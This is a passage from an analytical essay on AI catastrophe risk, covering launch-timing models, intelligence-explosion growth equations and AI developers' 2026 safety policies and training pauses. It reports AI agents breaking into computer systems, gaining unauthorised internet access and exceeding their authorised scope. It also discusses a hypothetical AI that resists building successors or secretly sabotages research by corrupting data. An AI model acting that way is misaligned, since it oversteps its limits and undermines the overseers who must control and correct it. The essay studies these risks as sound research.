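3. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two are equal, at *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*).

Bostrom's full formula also allows for deaths after a successful launch, which hardly changes the result. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year (*r* = 0.105), people should launch when *p* has fallen to about 19%, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%. If it removes half each year (*r* = 0.69), they should wait until *p* is about 3%, which takes about four years from the same start. If it removes only a hundredth each year (*r* = 0.01), the threshold is about 70%, so people starting at 50% should launch immediately.

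The cut-off also depends on age. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with 25 years left to live should accept a risk of up to about 27%, and someone with 50 years left about 15%. Bostrom notes that the sick and the poor also have more to gain from an early launch. Most people would be more cautious than these figures suggest, because few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom's later models account for this caution, and for people who care less about the distant future. Both generally favour a later launch, though caring less about the distant future can favour an earlier one if life after the launch would be much better.

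Even so, people who care only about their own survival would often want a pause. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study it and get its help. He therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. But he also says the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If a rival would launch as soon as it caught up, a pause longer than that lead would hardly protect the developer's own life. The wish to survive is therefore a much stronger reason for developers to slow down together than for any one of them to slow down alone.

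The surgery analogy is also flawed because a patient accepts the risk for themselves, whereas a developer would be choosing for about eight billion people, many of them young and healthy, who might refuse. Averages also obscure who dies and who benefits. In the simplest model, a certainty that superintelligence kills 96% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years counts the same as a 96% chance that it kills everyone. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances, but Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy.

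### People who have not been born

Bostrom's paper counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Jones counts them and finds that their effect depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With unlimited consumption, γ at 2 and unchanged mortality, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. The acceptable risk falls towards zero as the weight increases further, because society would be risking an endless future for a limited improvement.

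If AI halves mortality, counting future people raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is because every later generation would live longer too, and the population would grow faster, since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed.

That conclusion assumes a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk is lower. If humanity could otherwise last a million years, a ten-year delay would use up one part in 100,000 of its future. If all those years are equally valuable, the delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely.

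A developer who cared only about people alive today might launch at a 19% risk, while one who gave future generations equal weight would keep waiting as long as safety research made any real progress. Most of that difference comes from potential harm to future people, who cannot sue the developer or vote against it.

### When one optimist is enough

Developers who agreed on how much risk was acceptable could still disagree about how large the risk was. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens, even if all want the best for everyone. In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

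If five developers could each launch the same unsafe system, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five would correctly judge it unsafe would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one would launch it would therefore be 41%. With 20 developers, it would be 88%. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each of the five would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%.

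The developers could avoid most of these mistakes by deciding together. If a launch needed three votes out of five, the chance of a wrong decision would be below 1%. If it needed all five, the chance would be one in 100,000, but a single overcautious developer could block a safe system. A developer that thinks a system is safe when four well-informed competitors disagree also has good reason to doubt its own judgement.

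Real developers use similar methods and read the same research, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance of a launch would be 10%, and voting would not reduce it. Self-interest adds to the risk, because the developer with the most to gain from a launch may also be the quickest to believe the system is safe.

### Would an AI system build its own rival?

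The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that restraint might come from AI systems as well as from people. He argues that a more capable system would threaten the system that built it for the same reasons it would threaten humans. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, to describe a system that acts as if it had reasons to avoid something.

In his example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the stronger one takes apart the hardware the first one runs on. Giving both systems the same training target might not help, because systems often learn a different goal from the one training rewards. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. They trained it where keys were scarce, then tested it where there were twice as many keys as chests. The AI collected all the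 keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

Whether a system would hold back depends on whether it first learns to improve AI, to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor, or to align that successor with its own goals. Salib expects it to recognise the danger first, since most people can understand the danger but few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the systems can influence it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first. Pressure to compete might be less of a problem for AI systems than for developers, because there would be few AI systems at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code.

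The main reply is that a system can become more capable without putting its goals at much risk. It could run on faster chips, use better tools, make copies of itself and delete them after each task, or change itself in small, reversible steps. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would become rivals and that merely running faster might change how a system behaves. His answer is more convincing for a complete redesign than for a faster chip, and many modest improvements could add up to a large one.

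For now, companies decide whether to pursue AI self-improvement. The AI systems that write most of their code are apparently not holding back to protect goals of their own. Salib's argument may not apply to these systems yet, because it concerns systems that pursue lasting goals. He also accepts that people could push AI past human level themselves. A company would probably retrain or discard a system that refused to work on its successor.

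Salib suggests that a capable system might resist in secret by corrupting researchers' data or putting bugs in their code, and thereby save people from building superintelligence. But developers who couldn't stop a system from sabotaging their research would already have lost much of their control over it.

### Accidents that can happen only once

Customers, courts and investors mostly respond to harm that has already happened. When a car maker pays for faulty brakes, its rivals learn from the case and its insurer raises the premium. Self-interest should therefore be fairly good at preventing AI accidents that people can trace to a developer and cost less than the developer is worth. It may also prevent some catastrophes, if the same fault causes minor accidents first. For example, if an agent deletes a customer's files to finish a task sooner, its developer has a commercial reason to correct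 that tendency before a more powerful system has it. Fast self-improvement weakens this protection because it leaves less time to learn from minor accidents.

An irreversible catastrophe leaves no chance to learn from it. Requiring public permission could still help, because officials can refuse it before any harm occurs, but they would have to control how AI systems are built and used internally as well as how they are sold. Fear of death also acts in advance, giving developers a strong reason to avoid near-certain death. It gives them much less reason to avoid a 10% or 20% risk if they hope AI will let them live far longer or expect a rival to go ahead.

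None of these motives offers much protection against a usurper, who expects to survive and to control the courts afterwards.

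## How fast self-improvement can go

Self-improvement can become too fast for people to check even if it eventually ends or stops accelerating. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. Such a speed-up would satisfy premise 2 unless testing, law and rivals' defences kept pace.

Most of the mathematical work is about more extreme possibilities, in which progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds people or computing power, or capability rises without limit before a fixed date. Although the argument doesn't depend on either, whether progress keeps accelerating still matters to anyone trying to keep up. A regulator might adjust to a steady speed-up by hiring more testers, but accelerating progress would eventually overwhelm any fixed number of them.

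### The growth equation

Models of self-improvement usually begin with

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*,

where *A* measures AI capability, *k* sets the initial speed and *r* describes how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. The doublings get slower if *r* is below 1 and faster if it is above 1. The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 1 per year.

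| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | 62 years |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | 1.9 years |

When *r* is 1.5, all the doublings fit within two years, however many there are. On a graph, *A* climbs towards a vertical asymptote at year two. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects real capability to reach infinity. The equation would fail before then, but it could hold through a thousandfold gain first.

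The exponent *r* comes from a 1995 model of technological progress by Charles Jones, the economist who later studied how much extinction risk AI could justify. In his model,

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. Crowding among researchers determines *λ*. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but if it is 0.5, they duplicate one another's work so often that doubling progress takes four times as many. The other exponent, *β*, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *A* doubles, the percentage improvement that the same team can achieve in a year falls by a factor of 2^*β*.

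Now suppose that AI does all the research. If *A* is the efficiency of AI software and *C* is the available computing power, the amount of AI labour is *C* × *A*. Putting this in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

With computing power fixed, this is the original equation with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. Progress accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*, because the growing workforce then outweighs the growing difficulty. For example, *λ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.3 give *r* = 1.5, while *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1 give *r* = 0.5.

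In this version, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers but doesn't make each one more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. But this lower bound applies only once AI can do all the research, which no system can do yet.

### Improvement comes in cycles

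The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI system can't help with research until someone has designed it, trained it and put it to work. Ord calls the time from one system to its improved successor the generation time.

Let *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on be the lengths of successive cycles. Ord proves that capability can reach a vertical asymptote only under two conditions:

- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + … is finite, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a limited time.
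- The gains from all the cycles add up to infinity.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers work on the speed of the chips they run on. They take two years to double it, then one year to double it again because they now think twice as fast, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if each cycle takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large the finite gain per cycle is.

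Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the methods for the main phase of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades. The quickest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements soon.

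Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Suppose each cycle doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later cycle takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The first four doublings take less than two years. After that, capability doubles every month, a roughly 4,000-fold increase each year. Capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, but a legislature would find this growth about as hard to keep up with as growth that does reach an asymptote.

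Ord finds a similar course plausible, in which progress starts at a human pace, accelerates as automation shortens each cycle of improvement, continues at a fast but steady rate once the cycles can't get any shorter, and then levels off. It might level off far below the limits of intelligence because chips or training data run short, or because of some weakness in the system that started the process.

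Shorter generation times also give developers a stronger self-interested reason to skip testing, because a test of the same length takes up a larger share of each cycle. Suppose that each new system is twice as capable as the last and takes two months to build and one month to test. A developer that tests every system completes four cycles a year, which makes its systems 16 times as capable. A rival that skips the tests completes six cycles and reaches 64 times the starting capability, four times the first developer's level. If building took two years instead, skipping the same month of testing would put the rival only about 1% ahead after a year.

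A compulsory test between generations would set a minimum generation time for everyone. Ord suggests governments might require leading developers to report their generation times, which would at least show how short the cycles had become.

### Would AI researchers outrun the growing difficulty?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate the strength of the feedback in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all AI research and that the stock of chips stays fixed, so only software can improve. This type of explosion would concentrate power the most.

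They illustrate it with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second and third doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress accelerates as long as the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the number of AIs.

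Eth and Davidson also use the letter *r*, but for the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. We can call this the return to research. In Jones's model with steady growth, it equals *λ*/*β*, while Ord's *r* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both are above 1 exactly when *λ* is larger than *β*, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values differ. If *λ* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.3, Ord's *r* is 1.5 and the return to research is about 2.7.

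Researchers can estimate this return before AI takes over the research by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of human research. In image recognition it is about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is about 0.8 in computer chess, 1.1 in linear programming (a method for finding the best way to use limited resources) and 3.5 in programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust for improvements that these estimates miss, such as new abilities and better ways of adapting a trained system, and their best guess for AI software as a whole is between 1 and 4. Two of the adjustments could each double the estimate, so it depends on judgement nearly as much as on data.

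All the data come from years in which computing power grew quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimate may have come from better chips. Each increase in computing scale also made new, easy discoveries possible, and this would stop if hardware stayed fixed. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves open whether progress would accelerate or fizzle out.

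AI researchers could partly make up for a shortage of chips. They could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop unpromising ones early, or run small experiments and extrapolate. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But if each discovery needs thought and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, millions of extra researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

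Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls those findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This suggests that current research depends heavily on experiments, though AI researchers might not need as many.

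Training each new system also takes time. Eth and Davidson suggest that a developer whose training methods became 30 times as efficient could make the next system ten times as large and still train it in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay a software explosion rather than prevent it. By Ord's reasoning, once training time reaches a minimum, growth might continue at a very fast steady rate but could no longer approach an asymptote.

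AI software could improve quickly even if its progress gradually slowed. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they consider what would happen if automated AI research cut this to one month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times as efficient in under a year. With a return of 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, so the fifth would take less than five days.

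In the fizzle, AI would improve at roughly the estimated rate at which the best systems improve today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. Existing checks might therefore keep up. But the systems being checked could already do all AI research, and mistakes would matter much more.

### Objections to rapid growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are scientifically implausible, because good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up the rest of a process, and physical resources are limited. Jones's model already includes the first objection as *β*, so that dispute is about how large *β* is. The models leave out the other two unless someone adds them.

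Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in tasks such as chess. Ord answers this kind of claim by arguing that the result depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Chess ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially growing odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence. This uncertainty weakens Thorstad's objection, but it equally weakens any forecast that relies on capability growing exponentially.

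Slow steps are a more serious obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues show how a slow step can make acceleration temporary. Suppose that training a system has two stages, each of which uses half the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces the computing power needed for training to 55% of the original amount, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces it only to 50.5%. Progress then stalls until AI learns to improve the other stage too.

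Some researchers expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making an existing system run faster. New designs for AI systems are harder to evaluate. AI could therefore improve very quickly at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at medicine, persuasion or running a business. This would weaken the catastrophe argument for dangers that require broad abilities, but less so for hacking, where success is also easy to check.

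*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on CSET's workshop, describes a similar disagreement among the participants. Some thought that AI good enough to automate its own research would obviously be good at much else. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. If the second group is right, large effects outside the AI companies would come some time after research is automated inside them, which would give governments time to respond.

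Part of the dispute is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects friction to use up some of the gains, so he calls the process "lossy self-improvement". According to a note that two members of Cunningham's group wrote for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Others use it for any feedback, so people can agree about what AI is doing but disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

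Older objections to rapid self-improvement relied on the lack of any example. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that no AI system had shown sustained self-improvement and that people had made every major design breakthrough since 2023. He added that yearly gains on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6 between 2021 and 2025 while spending on research rose. But gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%, so this trend is weak evidence about whether AI can do research. His claim about self-improvement is harder to dismiss, but companies have published much more evidence on it since then.

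### How strong the feedback is now

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI takes over all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or computing power. In their model, this requires

return to research × *a* × *b* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage increase in research effort when AI becomes 1% more capable, and *b* is the percentage increase in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. If AI did all the research, and AI labour grew in proportion to efficiency, *a* × *b* would be 1 and only the return would matter. While people still do much of the work, a better AI system adds less to research effort. If the return were 2 and *a* × *b* were 0.4, their product would be 0.8 and progress would slow down without outside help.

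To apply the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives AI systems a single score for general capability. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since AI coding agents appeared, but they also see ample evidence that the effect has grown recently.

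The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and these reports can be misleading. Toner and colleagues mention a study in which AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down. In their METR note, the two co-authors call the calculation very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The return to research is also uncertain. It equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 each year, which differ partly because the studies count different improvements. If research effort tripled each year, the lowest estimate would imply a return of 1 and the highest a return of about 2.1. There are no public data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers, but companies could narrow this range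 by publishing how they divide their research spending.

Even if the condition isn't met, progress won't necessarily slow soon, because computing power is not fixed. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold each year. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second kind of feedback, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. This feedback depends on the self-interest of owners and investors, who will pay for the next round only if they expect a profit. It could keep capability accelerating even if software improvements alone could not, though the need for factories and power stations would make it slower.

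### What the companies report

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company has also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

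These two findings are compatible. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would become

1/(1 − *s*)

times as fast. A share of 26% would make it at most 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a share of 50%, and a tenfold speed-up would take 90%. The real effect could be smaller, since work led by AI takes time and people have to check it, or larger if AI also helps with the other 74%.

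By the same formula, increasing AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% would raise the maximum speed from ten times the human pace to a hundred times. Small effects so far are therefore weak evidence against large ones later. But the formula doesn't show that AI will ever do 90% of the work.

Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation might continue, which amount to different assumptions about that share and what it achieves:

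- In an explosion, AI takes over ever more of the work and soon overcomes each bottleneck.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over ever more of the work, but further improvements become so hard to find that capability levels off.
- Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, the tasks that AI can't do limit the speed of the whole, and the share stops well short of 100%.
- In an "expanding pie", research keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so they remain central even if progress is very fast.

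OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's next goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, is much more ambitious because it involves choosing the right question, which is a different skill from carrying out an assigned task.

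In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, the company's systems have improved on other tests without yet becoming much better at its actual research. As with most evidence on automation, outsiders have only the results that companies choose to publish.

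### What AI researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a fuller account of the 25 interviews with researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

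Many still doubted growth would be explosive, and 16 gave technical reasons. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen people distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that the most valuable ideas are rare exceptions, whereas AI systems tend to learn what is typical of their data. Two others thought producing ideas would be easy and the difficulty would be rejecting the bad ones.

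Employees of leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former employee said that people inside the companies had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress fail. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Either setting could distort judgement, since companies need to impress investors and academics gain respect by criticising.

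These numbers are best treated with some caution. The 182 people Field and colleagues invited were not a random sample. Field alone identified the themes, and an AI system sorted some of the answers into categories. In the paper's summary, 17 people expected the best research systems to stay internal, but in the detailed results, half of the 20 who answered clearly did.

More data may not resolve the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found that each side could explain away contrary evidence. Those who expected fast progress could blame AI's struggles with a mouse and keyboard on poor software tools that someone would soon improve. When AI took over more research tasks, those who expected a plateau could reply that these were the easy ones.

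Ord gives a mathematical reason for the same difficulty. Whether growth will approach an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the feedback, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle it without strong assumptions. Even monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would not show that growth was heading for an asymptote. Measurements close to the threshold are also too noisy to show which side of it a company is on.

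Better measurements could still give some warning, especially of the smaller speed-up that the catastrophe argument needs. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas and finally to directing research programmes. But they knew of no benchmarks for the last two stages, and warn that little data on them may exist until shortly before AI can do all the research.

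## Whether profit and politics weaken safety in practice

The danger of fast progress depends partly on whether the people in charge slow down when their checks fall behind. Premise 3 is that they gain privately from continuing, and premise 4 is that they therefore continue too long. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause, but a few months later it and OpenAI both paused some of their work, so there is now some evidence on each side.

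### A promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the rules required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. In its note on the 2024 version, Anthropic still referred to "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

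Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that commitment. Under it, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
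- **Every close competitor is careful.** Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have such models, or soon will, "are able to make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained". It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a rival merely has a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but "will not necessarily delay".

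Neither promise to delay covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the most dangerous situation according to the catastrophe argument. A company with a clear lead can wait without falling behind, and a company whose rivals are all waiting loses little by waiting too.

Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on all developers. It argued that if one paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

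GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second reason for dropping the rule. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold would have triggered expensive precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. This justification is debatable, but it is good evidence for premise 4 because it is an admission that a company's private interest can distort its judgement of danger.

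Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also accepts that readers easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A critic in an online discussion of the same title replied that the earlier policy was written as unconditional, so making it conditional was a massive change.

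The history partly supports each account. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's exception widened. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. From October 2024 it applied whenever another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. In 2026 the exception became the default, and the promise to pause applied only in exceptional cases.

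Anthropic added some obligations at the same time. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, aims to have outsiders review these reports, and sets itself public safety goals. Anthropic says it had met two of these goals by April 2026, including the launch of a set of ambitious research projects. These measures help outsiders see what the company is doing, but they don't oblige it to stop. For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that even its own chief executive couldn't use them to cause a catastrophe. It says it can't guarantee the safety of such models on its own.

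### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, including Anthropic, judged risk partly by comparison with other companies' models. The table shows the conditions as they stood then. Anthropic has since replaced its clause.

| Company | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
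| OpenAI | It can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | Its model is not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security" | It may lower its recommended level of security |
| Meta | A catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model" | Only then does the model count as a critical risk |
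| Microsoft | Its model adds to what people can do with existing tools, "including currently available open-weights models" | The addition counts towards the model's risk level |
| Amazon | Its model helps attackers "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | The model may reach a danger threshold |

OpenAI attached the strictest terms. It would lower its safeguards only if doing so did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also have to announce the change, remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support its claims.

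The companies reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. Google DeepMind argues that certain precautions protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". No company mentions the fear of losing business in its framework, but Williams and colleagues suspect that it plays a part.

The reasoning is most plausible for misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one company's model may gain little from a second, though they may not know about the first or may find the two more useful together. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because each unsafe system adds another chance of disaster.

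A company also has to judge what a competitor's model can do and how well the competitor protects it, though many safeguards are secret. Even a company's own models are hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. An executive who wants to release a model quickly has a motive to believe that competitors are careless.

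Whether such clauses lead to a race to the bottom depends on their wording. If every company must stay more protective than the careless rival it is responding to, none can become less protective than that rival, although the rival still determines how far the others can lower their standards. A clause that allows any small increase in risk doesn't limit how far risk can rise through repeated increases. If six companies take turns and each accepts 10% more risk than the one before, the risk is 77% above its starting level after one round and more than triple that level after two.

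Most AI companies' safety frameworks don't clearly require them to stop development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who makes the final decision. A company could follow such a framework fully and never pause, so its conduct is better evidence than the text of its framework.

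### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into computer systems without authorisation. OpenAI then paused its work twice and held back a model.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | Length | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release (summer) | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its new model Astra had critical hacking abilities | Two weeks | Resumed under stricter controls, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
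| Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No end date announced | OpenAI still cited it as held back on 18 November |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the largest run had restarted but some smaller experiments had not. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the second pause lasted 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the second pause to 2 September,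 but an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October would have begun around 20 September.

There is less evidence about the held-back model. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release after internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards, but OpenAI alone decides what those standards require.

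Anthropic also stopped some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also delayed pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training) of its new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. It is unclear from public reports whether all of Anthropic's work was back to normal by December.

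The cost of these decisions is hard to establish. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August and later of a competitive disadvantage from suspending training, but gave no figure for either. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who said OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That estimate does not cover the pause in training.

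Time may be a better measure. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. If a leading company is two to nine months ahead, as Greenblatt assumed, a 25-day pause would use up 9% to 41% of its lead. The true loss was smaller, because other research continued during the first pause and Anthropic was also delaying some of its work.

These were real sacrifices, and they show that a simple version of premise 4, that developers never stop, is false. The first pause also followed from a written promise. Fortune notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of danger. Binding rules can therefore affect what developers do, which counts against Anthropic's decision to drop its own.

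Other facts fit premise 4 better. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered all the training in which models used tools. It has since extended the monitoring, which uses roughly 20% of the computing power that runs the monitored models. OpenAI had been saving that computing power while outsiders bore part of the risk. This may have been an honest mistake about where the danger lay, but it is the kind of mistake we would expect if premise 3 is true.

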